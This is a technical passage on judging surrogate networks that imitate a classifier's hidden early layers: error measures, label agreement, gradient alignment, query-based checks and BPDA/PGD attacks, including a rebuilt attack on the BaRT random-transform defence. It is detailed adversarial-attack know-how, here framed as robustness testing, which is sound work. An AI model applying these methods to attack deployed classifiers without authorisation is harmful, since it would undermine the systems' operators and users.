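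V also has to be calculated around each feature's own average. Suppose one channel averages 0, another averages 10, and each has a variance of 1. Around their common average of 5, the variance is 26. A surrogate that had learned only the two averages would have an MSE of 1. Its NMSE would be 1 by the formula above, but 0.04 if the tester divided by 26.

### Sums, averages and distances

Papers also differ in whether they average the squared errors or add them up. For a front that outputs 64 channels of 16 by 16, or 16,384 features, the same surrogate can produce any of these figures:

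| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | average over features | 0.01 |
| RMSE | √0.01 | 0.1 |
| Summed squared error per image | 16,384 × 0.01 | 163.84 |
| Distance between feature arrays | √163.84 | 12.8 |

*Feature Starvation* uses "MSE" for the summed version. In *Unsupervised Head Network Personalization for Split Computing via Federated Learning*, Horikawa and Nishio (2026) train a small network to replace a classifier's first layers, with a loss that sums the squared errors over both the features and the training images. Doubling the number of images would therefore double the loss even if the network stayed the same. This doesn't harm training, because the same weights minimize all these versions. It matters when comparing figures from different papers, which here could differ by a factor of 16,384 or more.

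Scaling the feature arrays to unit length causes a similar confusion. For two arrays a and b of length 1, the squared distance is

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b = 2(1 − cos(a, b))

and the MSE is this divided by D. Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, use the relation to argue that training a copy with MSE also raises its cosine similarity to the original. With 16,384 features, two completely unrelated arrays have a cosine of about 0 and an MSE of 0.00012. A tester who had normalised the features this way and was hoping for an MSE below 0.01 would succeed with any surrogate at all.

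Cosine similarity is easier to interpret than the MSE, but it omits information. Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues centred and normalised the outputs of several image encoders before comparing them. A copy of a CIFAR-10 encoder scored 0.95 when its queries came from CIFAR-10 and 0.504 when they were photos of house numbers, while independently trained encoders scored below 0.001. By the formula, 0.504 corresponds to a squared distance of 0.99, and an array of zeros would get 1. So a copy can resemble the original far more than an independently trained encoder does and still have an error about as large as that of an all-zero output. The cosine also ignores scale, so it is useful mainly as a diagnostic. A high cosine with a poor MSE suggests that the surrogate's scale or offset is wrong.

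### Errors that an average conceals

Normalising the error over all channels together can hide a channel that the surrogate never learned. Suppose 63 channels each have a variance of 1 and the last has a variance of 0.01. If the surrogate reproduces the 63 with an MSE of 0.01 and always outputs the mean of the last, that channel's MSE is also 0.01, so even a list of raw errors by channel would not reveal the failure. Dividing each channel's MSE by its own variance gives 0.01 for the 63 and 1 for the last.

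*Hyper-Representations as Generative Models* (2022) found this effect in networks that reconstruct the weights of other networks. Two of these networks had an R² of about 70%, but the one trained on plain MSE reconstructed two layers badly, because the weights in those layers varied little and contributed little to the loss. Normalising the loss layer by layer spread the error more evenly. The training loop above already divides by each channel's standard deviation, but the plain MSE it prints at the end is not normalised.

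Averaging the MSE over images can also hide a large error on a single image. If 99 images have an MSE of 0.005 and one has 0.505, the average is 0.01. A tester should also look at the worst images, which may share a feature such as large dark areas.

If the front's output for the same image varies randomly, this noise puts a lower limit on the MSE. The tester can estimate the limit by recording each image twice and computing the mean squared difference between the two recordings, then halving it because both contain noise.

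An attack soon moves away from ordinary photos, so the tester also needs the error on perturbed inputs. This means sending altered images x′ through the real front, both with random noise and with changes crafted on the surrogate, at the ε that the attack will use. The variance V is too lenient a yardstick here. If the perturbation changes the real features by a mean square of only 0.004, a surrogate with an MSE of 0.01 may have missed the change entirely. A stricter measure compares the two changes:

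mean of ([s(x′) − s(x)] − [e(x′) − e(x)])² / mean of (e(x′) − e(x))²

A value of 1 means the surrogate does no better than predicting that the features stay the same. For very small perturbations, this measure becomes a test of the surrogate's derivatives, which can be wrong even when its outputs are nearly right.

### Following the error through the tail

A feature error matters to the classifier only if it changes the class scores. Suppose the tail stretches distances by at most a factor of K, its Lipschitz constant:

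‖c(z′) − c(z)‖ ≤ K · ‖z′ − z‖

where z = e(x) are the real features, z′ = s(x) are the imitated ones, and the scores are those before any conversion to probabilities. This gives a condition under which the class can't change:

1. The distance between z and z′ is √(D · MSE), using the error for this particular image.
2. The scores, taken together as one vector, therefore move by at most K times that distance.
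3. For a rival class to overtake the winner, the rival's score has to rise and the winner's has to fall by a combined amount equal to the gap between them. If the whole vector moves by m, the combined amount is largest when the two scores move by m/√2 each in opposite directions, which makes √2 · m.
4. The label therefore stays the same as long as the gap between the top two scores is greater than √2 · K · ‖z′ − z‖.

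In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this result for whole networks, with a change to the input image in place of the feature error. The proof works for any function with a known K, so it also applies to a tail.

For the surrogate with 16,384 features and an MSE of 0.01, if the tail has K = 2, the right-hand side is 1.414 × 2 × 12.8, or about 36. If an image's top two scores differ by only 5, the bound therefore guarantees nothing. A guarantee would require an MSE below 0.00019, about 52 times smaller.

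Yet the label probably won't change. The figure of 36 assumes that the whole error points in the direction that most reduces the winning class's lead. If the tail is linear, the error changes the gap only through its component along a single weight vector, whose length is at most √2 · K, or 2.83. An error in a random direction has only about 1/√16,384, or 1/128, of its length along that vector, so it would typically change the gap by no more than 0.28. Real errors are not random, though. For example, a surrogate with too narrow a receptive field makes similar mistakes at every edge. The true effect is between 0 and 36, and the MSE alone isn't enough to narrow that range.

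K is also hard to obtain. Khromov and Singh (2023) point out in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* that computing it exactly is NP-hard, which in practice rules it out for large networks. The usual substitute is the product of the layers' largest stretches. This product tends to overestimate K, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. If one layer doubles horizontal distances and the next doubles vertical ones, the product is 4, although no distance more than doubles. With twenty such layers in alternation, the product is about a million, while the true value is 1,024.

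The overestimate is large in trained networks too. For an ordinary small network, Tsuzuku and colleagues computed a constant about 40 times the steepest gradient they could find. *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports a product of 727 for a network whose largest measured stretch was 19.28. Because the MSE is a squared quantity, using 727 instead of 19.28 would require an MSE about 1,400 times smaller. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier with 50 layers, Khromov and Singh found that the product was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the largest stretch they measured. They give no product for vision transformers because attention layers have no such upper limit. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) call the product "overly pessimistic" and recommend building networks with a small known constant from the start, but a tester has to use the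 existing tail.

A measured stretch is usually much closer to the true value than the product is, but it can't support a guarantee, because the tester may have missed a steeper point. In a two-dimensional toy problem, Khromov and Singh measured a stretch of 136 at the training points and 144 when they sampled the whole space densely, while the product was 389. A tester who has the tail can instead run z and z′ through it and check whether the class is the same.

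### Accuracy, agreement and equivalence

This check measures one of three goals that Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish for someone copying a classifier:

- Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the copy gives the true label.
- Fidelity is how often the copy matches the target, on a chosen set of inputs and by a chosen measure of similarity. Jagielski and colleagues use label agreement, the share of inputs to which both give the same label, right or wrong.
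- Functional equivalence means that the two give the same output for every possible input.

In the form that Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, write out, label agreement is a simple count. For a surrogate front with the real tail, it is

agreement = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[label of c(s(xᵢ)) = label of c(e(xᵢ))]

where the bracket counts 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't.

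*In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) links the choice between accuracy and fidelity to the attacker's motive. Someone who steals a model to avoid paying for it wants accuracy, and benefits if the copy corrects the original's mistakes. Someone who copies a model to prepare another attack, such as a tester crafting adversarial examples, wants fidelity, which includes reproducing those mistakes.

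Accuracy is a poor measure of agreement. If the target and the copy are each right on 90% of images, they may agree on anything from 80% to 100%. Horikawa and Nishio joined their imitated first layers to the rest of the real network and lost 3 to 5 percentage points of accuracy. That figure is relevant to their purpose, a cheaper camera, but it doesn't show how many labels changed. A drop from 90% to 87% could mean that 3% of the labels went from right to wrong, or that 8% did and another 5% went from wrong to right. Agreement would be at least 10 points lower in the second case. Matsubara and colleagues (2021), in *Split Computing and Early Exiting for Deep Learning Applications*, describe the same training method and list accuracy among its measures of success.

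Testing a finite set of images cannot establish functional equivalence. Jagielski and colleagues showed that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard in general, even with access to the weights of both, and here the front's weights are hidden. A claim of fidelity therefore needs to name the inputs used to measure it.

Agreement varies greatly between sets of inputs. Jagielski and colleagues trained ten copies of a classifier for small pictures of clothing, using the same labelled data but different random starting weights and a different order of training images. The copies gave the same label for 93.4% of ordinary test images, 67.1% of adversarial examples (made on the original with FGSM at ε = 25/255), and 60.2% of random noise images. When the starting weights and order were held fixed, leaving only small irregularities in the graphics processor's arithmetic, the figures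 were still only 93.7%, 73.6% and 65.7%. These copies learned from the original's class outputs. Training on features constrains a surrogate front much more tightly, so its agreement could be considerably higher, but the drop from ordinary to adversarial inputs is a good reason to measure agreement on both.

### Equal errors, different labels

Two surrogates with the same MSE can differ in label agreement, even when the tail takes only two features. Suppose the tail outputs "bicycle" if the first feature is positive and "car" if it is negative, and does not use the second feature. Surrogate P reproduces the first feature exactly but is off by 0.5 on the second. Surrogate Q is off by 0.5 on the first feature and reproduces the second exactly.

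| Image | Real features | Real label | P's features | Label with P | Q's features | Label with Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 1.0) | bicycle | (0.2, 1.5) | bicycle | (−0.3, 1.0) | car |
| 2 | (−0.4, 0.6) | car | (−0.4, 0.1) | car | (0.1, 0.6) | bicycle |
| 3 | (0.9, −0.5) | bicycle | (0.9, 0.0) | bicycle | (0.4, −0.5) | bicycle |
| 4 | (−1.1, −1.1) | car | (−1.1, −0.6) | car | (−0.6, −1.1) | car |
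| MSE | | | 0.125 | | 0.125 | |
| NMSE | | | 0.2 | | 0.2 | |
| Label agreement | | | 100% | | 50% | |

Normalising the error doesn't help, because both surrogates are compared with the same real features. Errors by channel would show that P and Q fail on different channels, but you would have to know which feature the tail uses to tell which failure is worse. Q's two wrong labels are on the images closest to the boundary, where the gap between the scores is smallest, as expected from the bound.

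Gao and colleagues saw the same thing in a language model. They replaced the values inside GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, with an autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. At equal MSE, one type of autoencoder worsened the predictions less than the others did. Within a single type, however, the MSE and the loss in prediction quality fell together in a regular way as the autoencoders got larger.

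MSE is therefore a reasonable way to rank surrogates of the same design, for example to decide which saved version to keep. *STResNet & STYOLO* (2026) uses it to rank hundreds of compressed versions of image networks without retraining each one. MSE improved consistently as the compression became milder, while several other quick scores failed to improve.

### What to report in place of a threshold

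No single MSE value separates good surrogates from bad ones. The MSE changes with the units, and the acceptable error depends on which features the tail uses and how close its top two scores are. A normalised threshold wouldn't transfer well either, because some layers are much harder to imitate than others. *Folding Language Models into Themselves* (2026) replaced pairs of neighbouring layers in one language model with a single shared block and, before any training, measured an NMSE between 0.008 and 0.018 for the middle pairs. The NMSE was 20 to 200 times higher for the first three pairs and the last pair. A surrogate with an MSE below 0.01 can also give a weak attack if its gradients are poor.

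*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), though its subject is particle physics, has a reporting format that suits a hidden front. It gives the R² of the reconstructed features, then separately passes them through the unchanged later layers and compares the resulting error with that from average features. For a surrogate front, a reviewer would need:

- the MSE per feature, the number of features, their variance and the NMSE, all on images kept out of training
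- the NMSE of the worst channels and the worst images
- the same errors on perturbed inputs, with the type and size of the perturbation
- label agreement through the real tail, on clean and on perturbed inputs, next to the target's own accuracy
- the agreement that the average features achieve when the tester feeds them to the tail for every image

The last figure is about 10% for ten equally common classes, since the tail then always predicts the same class. The choice of baseline can matter a great deal. Replacing the values with zeros does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues put their largest autoencoder's reconstruction into GPT-4, and by a common measure that uses this baseline, it preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. But the resulting model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget.

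The report should also state the number of test images, because the margin of error depends on it. An agreement of 95% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points when measured on 1,000 images and about 4.3 when measured on 100. The larger margin is too wide to distinguish a surrogate that changes 5% of the labels from one that changes about 8%.

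## Why matching outputs need not mean matching gradients

By the chain rule, the attack gets its direction from J_s(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L. With BPDA, the tail always receives the real features, so the surrogate contributes only its Jacobian, J_s(x). MSE compares the values s(x) and e(x), not their derivatives.

Two functions can stay close together everywhere and still have very different slopes. Take a front with one input and one output, and a surrogate that adds a fine ripple to it:

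s(x) = e(x) + a sin(kx)

Suppose the surrogate outputs e(x) + a sin(kx), where e(x) is the true output. The squared error averages a²/2 whatever k is, but the error in the derivative is ak cos(kx), which grows with k. With a = 0.01 and k = 500, the MSE is 0.00005 and the derivative is off by as much as 5. If e(x) = x for inputs between 0 and 1, the normalised MSE is 0.0006, which looks excellent. But the true slope is 1, while the surrogate's slope swings between −4 and 6 and has the wrong sign on about 44% of inputs.

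A surrogate can also have inaccurate outputs but exact gradients. For example, s(x) = e(x) + 5 has an MSE of 25 but the same derivative as e(x), so BPDA would get the correct gradient from it.

### What the training pairs leave open

A finite set of training pairs leaves the slopes free in much the same way, though training is unlikely to produce a sine wave. Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, proved that for any finite set of inputs, and any choice of values and gradients at those inputs, some ReLU network matches both. Zero training error is therefore compatible with any gradients at the training inputs. A convolutional surrogate has less freedom because it shares weights, and a low error on fresh images restricts its gradients further.

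Training or testing on fresh photos doesn't expose errors in directions in which photos never vary. Suppose e(x) = x₁ + x₂ for two neighbouring pixels that are equal in every photo. The surrogate s(x) = 2x₁ then has no error on any photo, but its gradient is (2, 0), the true one is (1, 1), and the cosine between them is 0.71. In real photos neighbouring pixels are only nearly equal, so the error would be small instead of zero. An adversarial change can push the two pixels in opposite directions, producing an image on which the surrogate and the front disagree.

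### What an inaccurate gradient costs

Let g be the true gradient of the target's loss at x, and ĝ the surrogate's estimate of it. A sign step changes each pixel value by ε · sign(ĝᵢ), so to first order the target's loss rises by

ε · Σᵢ gᵢ sign(ĝᵢ) = ε · (sum of |gᵢ| where the signs match − sum of |gᵢ| where they differ)

The best possible rise is ε · Σᵢ |gᵢ|, with every sign correct. Let p be the share of Σᵢ |gᵢ| that belongs to pixels with matching signs. Dividing the actual rise by the best one gives

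p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

An agreement of 70% therefore gives 40% of the possible gain, 50% gives nothing, and anything lower reduces the loss. A step with 70% agreement at ε = 0.031 raises the loss as much as a step with perfect agreement at ε = 0.0124, which is about three brightness levels instead of eight.

Because p weights each pixel by the size of its true gradient, it can differ from the fraction of signs that match. Suppose the true gradient at four pixels is (7, 1, 1, 1). A surrogate that gets only the first sign right matches 25% of the signs, but p is 0.7 and the step achieves 40% of the best gain. If it instead gets only the other three right, it matches 75% of the signs, but p is 0.3 and the step lowers the loss.

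A Euclidean step limits the total length of the change instead of the change to each pixel, so the attacker moves ε along ĝ/‖ĝ‖. The loss rises by ε · g·ĝ/‖ĝ‖, and the largest possible rise is ε‖g‖. The share of the possible gain is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. In the four-pixel example, ĝ = (7, −1, −1, −1) has a cosine of 0.88 with the true gradient, so the same surrogate gives 88% of the possible gain with a Euclidean step but only 40% with a sign step. Because the two shares can differ this much, the tester should use the measure that matches the attack.

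An attack can succeed with a poor estimate of the gradient. *Prior Convictions* (2018) describes an experiment that kept the correct sign for a random 20% of the gradient's entries and gave the rest random signs. About half of the random signs are correct by chance, so the fraction of correct signs, p, is about 0.6 and the expected gain is 20% of the maximum. A single step still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images. The same fraction of the maximum gain would achieve less against a classifier whose loss rises more slowly.

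### Where the first-order estimate fails

The formulas use the gradient at one point, but an attack moves away from that point. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) measured how quickly gradients change direction by comparing a classifier's gradient at an image with its gradients at copies carrying random noise of at most 1/255 per pixel value. The average cosine was 0.64 for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 and 0.36 for Swin-B, a transformer. It was at least 0.98 for the three classifiers trained on adversarial examples. An attack with ε = 8/255 may move eight times as far as that noise, so for an ordinary classifier, p at the clean image describes little beyond the first small step.

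In the sine example, the surrogate's slope at a single point is misleading, but its output change over a larger step is accurate. A step of 0.031 covers about two and a half ripples, and over that distance the surrogate's output changes by the same amount as the front's to within 0.02. If the tester averages the surrogate's gradient over copies of x with added noise of standard deviation 0.004, about one brightness level, the largest slope error drops from 5 to 0.68 and the slope has the right sign everywhere.

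PGD averages out some gradient errors because it computes a new gradient at every step. Athalye and colleagues attribute BPDA's success with an imperfect stand-in to this. The averaging helps when the errors differ from step to step, but a surrogate that receives no input from part of each feature's patch makes similar errors throughout, and more steps won't cancel them.

A perturbation can also raise the loss without changing the predicted class. If an image's top two scores are almost tied, a tenth of the possible increase in loss may be enough to change the prediction, while another image is still classified correctly after the best possible step. The target's own gradient is also sometimes a poor guide for an attack. Athalye and colleagues list symptoms of this, including single-step attacks that beat iterative ones and random sampling that finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks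 find none. Matching such a gradient closely is of little use, and the gradient of a smoother surrogate may work better than the exact one.

### Why noisy training inputs help

Hashemi and colleagues' substitutes gave better attacks when the training set included noisy copies of the images. To see why, let r(x) = s(x) − e(x) be the error in one feature, and add independent noise u with mean zero and variance σ² to each pixel value.

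1. For small noise, r(x + u) ≈ r + u·∇r + ½ uᵀHu, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of r.
2. Squaring this and dropping everything beyond second order in u leaves r² + 2r(u·∇r) + (u·∇r)² + r · uᵀHu.
3. On average over the noise, the second term vanishes, the third becomes σ²|∇r|², and uᵀHu becomes σ² times the sum of H's diagonal, which is the Laplacian ∇²r.

The expected squared error is therefore about

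r² + σ² (|∇r|² + r ∇²r)

Once the surrogate fits the clean images well, r is close to zero, so the Laplacian term becomes negligible. The remaining term, σ²|∇r|², directly penalizes the gradient error.

Suppose the training inputs in the sine example all fall where sin(kx) = 0. The training error is then zero, although the slope is off by 5 at every input. With noise of σ = 0.001, the formula gives an expected error of 0.000025 (the exact value is 0.00002), so training now penalizes the ripple. The penalty is weak because it is multiplied by σ². If the training inputs already covered the whole range densely, noise would add nothing, since the gradient and Laplacian terms cancel when averaged over x. Photos never come close to covering a space of 3,072 dimensions, so this limitation hardly matters for images.

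Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, derived the same penalty without the Laplacian term, because they approximated both networks as linear near x. For ReLU networks this approximation is exact as long as the noise is too small to switch any unit on or off. They also showed that if noise is added to the input but the training target stays fixed, the penalty is σ²|∇s|², which pushes the surrogate's gradient towards zero. A tester who adds noise to x but reuses the old recording of e(x) is therefore training the surrogate to be flat.

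*Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) argues that Gaussian noise is inefficient for images because most random directions lead away from realistic images, so the noisy copies reveal little about how the copied network responds to realistic changes. The paper uses that network's Jacobian to choose the direction of each perturbation, and conjectures that this needs fewer samples. The tester can't access the hidden layers' Jacobian but can use the surrogate's, for example by adding half-finished attack images to the training set with their true features. Unrealistic directions also matter more here than for ordinary accuracy, because the attack can use them.

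### Training on derivatives directly

If the derivatives are available, the tester can put them into the loss. Czarnecki and colleagues call this Sobolev training. For a function f and a network m that imitates it, they minimise the average of

‖m(x) − f(x)‖² + ‖∇m(x) − ∇f(x)‖²

"Sobolev Training for Neural Networks" tested matching slopes as well as values on seven standard two-dimensional functions, with between 20 and 10,000 training points. On six of them, matching the slopes reduced the test error, often by orders of magnitude. The exception was Ackley's function, which is covered in small, closely spaced bumps. With few points, matching the slopes made the fit worse there, because the slope on the side of a bump doesn't indicate the overall trend. With enough points, it reduced the error there too. Hidden early layers with a jagged response could cause the same problem.

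For functions with many outputs, Czarnecki and colleagues avoid computing the full Jacobian by matching the gradient of a weighted sum of the outputs, with random weights v. This requires backpropagating through f, which a tester can't do when the front is hidden. They note that finite differences can replace derivatives when f is a black box. Each pair of queries at x + du and x − du lets the tester estimate how the front responds to a change along one input direction u, and match that estimate to J_s(x) · u.

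Srinivas and Fleuret tried derivative matching on image networks. They trained a small student network on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photos in 100 classes, using both the correct labels and the outputs of a larger teacher. To save computation, they matched the gradient of only one output per image.

| Training images per class | Outputs matched | Outputs and gradients matched |
|---|---|---|
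| 1 | 12.13% | 13.78% |
| 5 | 26.97% | 33.39% |
| 50 | 46.47% | 49.49% |
| 100 | 50.92% | 52.43% |
| 500 | 56.65% | 54.57% |

The figures measure the student's accuracy, not how well the gradients matched. The extra term might therefore help a surrogate used for an attack even at 500 images per class, where accuracy fell. Their experiment matching gradients at different depths of a network is more relevant to a hidden front. Training reduced the gradient error by 25.88% at the shallowest layer they tried and by 1.25% at the deepest. Early layers are evidently easier to match, though about three quarters of the error remained.

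### Does alignment predict transfer?

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived the cosine result above and tested it in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* In one experiment, they trained targets on 5,900 images of handwritten 8s and 9s, and surrogates on a separate 5,900, without querying the targets. They used five types of differentiable classifier, from linear models to small neural networks, each in a simple and a complex version. For every pairing of surrogate and target, they measured the average cosine between the two gradients on unmodified test images. They compared it with the ratio of the target's test error under the transferred attack to its error under an attack with full access to the target. The correlation between the cosine and this ratio was statistically significant. An experiment on Android malware, where the attack could add up to 30 features to an app, confirmed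 the main findings.

Alignment measures only how much of the possible gain the attack achieves. The possible gain depends on the size of the target's gradient, so an attack built on a well-aligned surrogate can still fail if that gradient is small.

They also measured how much a surrogate's loss at a given point varies when it is retrained on a different sample of the same kind of data. Surrogates with more variable losses transferred worse, and the simpler, more strongly regularised version of each type usually transferred better. They attribute this to attacks on an irregular loss surface climbing a nearby peak that exists only in that surrogate. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) similarly reports that a training step that improved transfer also flattened the surrogate's loss surface. Keeping the surrogate simple needs care with a hidden front, because a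 network that is too small can't fit the features at all. Training three surrogates on different subsets of the pairs and comparing their gradients is a safer use of the idea, since at least two must be wrong wherever all three disagree.

Two studies from 2026 found no link between gradient agreement at the clean image and the outcome of transfer attacks. Jiang and Chen studied a common transfer-attack technique that randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation. In one test, they used 311 ImageNet photos that both the surrogate and the target classified correctly. For each photo, they measured how much the technique changed the agreement between the two models' gradient signs at the clean image, and whether it changed the outcome of a ten-step attack. The correlation was 0.02 (p = 0.48). Across eight surrogate–target pairs, the change in agreement at the clean image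 was never significantly related to the outcome, but sign agreement averaged over all ten steps was related to it in all eight, with a median correlation of 0.22.

This is good evidence that the clean image is the wrong place to measure alignment when predicting what happens to a single photo, but weaker evidence against alignment in general. The trick barely changed alignment at the clean image, by 0.0053 on average for the ordinary surrogate and −0.0004 for the robust ones, so there was little variation for anything to correlate with. The measure also counts all pixels equally, whereas the gain depends on the weighted share p. Even the ten-step average explains only about 5% of the variation between photos.

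In *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, Islam and Shihavuddin (2026) compared whole models instead of single inputs. Their classifiers detect cyberattacks on an electricity grid from eight input values. Attacks crafted on a small neural network lowered a simulated quantum classifier's score by 0.268, while attacks crafted on the quantum classifier lowered the neural network's score by only 0.058. Yet the alignment at clean inputs was nearly the same in both directions, at 0.398 and 0.364. Across all pairings, the rank correlation between alignment and damage was 0.20 (p = 0.70).

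The neural network was badly trained. It labelled 96.6% of inputs as attacks when the true share was 71%, and it scored slightly worse than random guessing, so an attack on it had few correct answers to change. After Islam and Shihavuddin retrained it with balanced class weights, the ratio between the two directions fell from 4.6 to 0.9. They concluded that alignment had failed to explain the asymmetry because the bad fit had caused it. The sample was also tiny. A correlation of 0.20 with p = 0.70 corresponds to about six pairings, and a correlation across six pairings would have to be nearly 0.9 to be significant.

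This does not contradict Demontis and colleagues' result, which concerns averages over many images and many pairs of fairly simple models. Measuring gradient alignment at clean images is a reasonable way to choose between surrogates, but a tester who wants to know why particular attacks fail should measure it along the attack's path.

### Checking the gradient with queries alone

Demontis and colleagues point out that an attacker without access to the target can't measure alignment directly. A tester who can send chosen inputs through the front can estimate it with finite differences. If the tail is known, the steps for a sign attack are:

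1. Compute ĝ, the gradient that the attack would use at x.
2. Pick 200 pixel values at random. For each one, record the front's features with that value raised by a small amount d and again with it lowered by d.
3. Subtract the second recording from the first, divide by 2d, and take the dot product with ∇_z L at the real features. The result is an estimate of gᵢ, the true gradient at that pixel value.
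4. Add up |gᵢ| over the pixel values where gᵢ and ĝᵢ have the same sign, and divide by the total over all 200. This estimates p, and 2p − 1 is the share of the possible gain.

This takes 400 queries per image, whereas measuring the full gradient of a 32-by-32 colour image in the same way takes 6,144. The margin of error for one image is about 6 percentage points if the gradient's entries are similar in size, and larger if a few entries dominate.

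For a Euclidean attack, the tester needs the cosine between the surrogate's gradient ĝ and the true gradient g. One pair of queries along ĝ/‖ĝ‖ gives the true slope in the surrogate's direction. Fifty more pairs along random directions v, with every entry +1 or −1, give an estimate of ‖g‖, because (g·v)² averages ‖g‖². Dividing the slope by this norm estimates the cosine, using 102 queries in total.

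If the tail is unknown but the target returns class scores, the tester can compute the loss at both inputs and use the difference. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) describes this as the usual black-box approach. If the target returns only labels, most small changes to the input leave the label unchanged. The tester can still compare J_s(x) · v with the change in the recorded features, but can't learn how much the tail amplifies the errors.

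The step d must be small enough that the gradient changes little within it, but large enough that the difference isn't lost to rounding. When the device accepts only ordinary 8-bit images, d can't be smaller than 1/255. Repeating a few measurements with d halved or doubled should give nearly the same numbers. If the front rounds its input, a tiny d gives a difference of zero, so the tester should use a d larger than the rounding interval to measure the trend that an attack can exploit.

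A bug in the tester's code can make a good surrogate look bad. To check for bugs, the tester can run the same procedure with the surrogate in place of the front, which should give p close to 1, and with random numbers in place of ĝ, which should give about 0.5. Islam and Shihavuddin used finite differences in this way to verify the gradient formula of one of their surrogates. Once both controls pass, the tester can repeat the measurement on images saved partway through a PGD run, where a surrogate trained only on clean photos is most likely to be inaccurate.

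## Attack tests when the later layers are known

A tester who has the real tail can attach it to the surrogate front. The combined classifier c(s(x)) is differentiable end to end, so the tester can run standard PGD on it and then test the resulting images on the real target. A tester who can also query the real front during the attack can instead use BPDA, with the real front on the forward pass and the surrogate only on the backward pass.

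### Which front to run forward

Both methods multiply the tail's gradient by the surrogate's Jacobian. BPDA evaluates that gradient at the real features, e(x), while an attack that uses the surrogate on both the forward and backward passes evaluates it at the imitated features, s(x).

Suppose the tail contains the unit ReLU(z₁ − 1), and the first feature is 1.2 in the real network but 0.9 in the surrogate. The unit is active in the real network, so changing z₁ changes the class scores. If the attack uses the surrogate for both the forward and backward passes, the unit is inactive and its derivative is zero, so the gradient omits this unit's contribution. The 0.3 error in one feature causes this even if the surrogate's Jacobian is exact.

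With BPDA, the tester also sees the target's real loss at every step and can keep the best image found along the way. An attack that uses the surrogate on both passes shows the tester only the loss of c(s(x)), which can keep rising long after the attack has stopped affecting the target. However, it needs no queries until the end, while BPDA with 40 steps on 1,000 images takes 40,000 queries, or 400,000 if the front is random and the tester averages ten draws per step.

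The result of either attack is hard to interpret without a baseline. If accuracy falls from 90% to 65%, the surrogate may have done well against a robust classifier or badly against a fragile one. One baseline is random noise within the same ε. Another is the same attack with the surrogate replaced by a function that needs no training, such as the identity function when the features have the shape of an image. The most informative baseline is an attack with exact gradients, but the tester can run it only on a similar model whose early layers are known.

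### Random image transforms

An experiment on Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a defence that Raff, Sylvester and colleagues proposed in 2019, includes two of these comparisons. BaRT applies a random selection of edits to each image before classifying it, including crops, blurs, colour changes, added noise and JPEG compression. Some of these edits have no useful derivative, so Raff and colleagues tested the defence with BPDA, using a trained network to stand in for each edit. They reported robust accuracy 24 times higher than that of earlier defences.

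Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, checked whether this test had been strong enough. The original code wasn't public, so they rebuilt the defence with 26 kinds of edit, drawing ten at random each time. The edited photos then went to a ResNet-50 that they had trained on edited photos from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They attacked 1,000 photos with 40 PGD steps of size 4/255 and ε = 16/255, averaging the gradient over several random draws.

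Sitawarin and colleagues built the stand-ins with Raff and colleagues' architecture, which has six stride-1 convolutions, the first five with 5-by-5 kernels and the last with a 3-by-3 kernel. Each network takes the image, two channels of pixel coordinates, and the edit's random settings, such as blur strength, copied to every pixel. They trained each network for ten epochs to minimise the distance between its output and the edited photo, and every network reached a per-pixel MSE below 0.01.

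The attack was run on the full defence and on a version with only the 21 differentiable edits, where exact gradients were available for comparison. The figures are the classifier's accuracy under attack.

| Gradient used for the edits | 26 edits | 21 differentiable edits |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Trained networks | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity function | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact where possible, trained networks elsewhere | 25.24% | – |
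| Exact | – | 26.06% |

On the differentiable version, exact gradients took 61 points off the accuracy and the trained networks only 22. Treating every edit as if it did nothing took off 46, so the tester would have done better without training any networks. (The row for trained networks includes a few edits for which Sitawarin and colleagues used the identity.)

"Exact" needs a small qualification. JPEG compression and colour reduction involve rounding, which gives no usable gradient. Sitawarin and colleagues replaced it, on both passes, with

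round(x) + (x − round(x))³

This formula differs from true rounding by at most an eighth of a rounding step, and its slope is never negative. When the tester knows what an operation does, such a formula is a good alternative to a trained network.

### What the MSE of 0.01 meant

Sitawarin and colleagues don't state the pixel scale for their MSE, but their attack code clips pixel values to between 0 and 1. On that scale, an MSE of 0.01 is a root mean squared error of 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels. The attack could change each pixel by at most 16. A network could therefore meet the limit with a typical error larger than the whole adversarial change. (On a scale of 0 to 255, the typical error would be a tenth of one brightness level. That is hard to believe, since the published picture of the network's imitation of a crop is visibly wrong.)

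The MSE limit of 0.01 is also loose compared with the variation in photographs. ImageNet pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.23 and a variance of about 0.05, so the limit is a normalised MSE of roughly 0.2. A network could pass on a mild edit without having learned anything about it. For example, if the edit brightened every pixel by 0.1, a network that copied its input would have an MSE of exactly 0.01.

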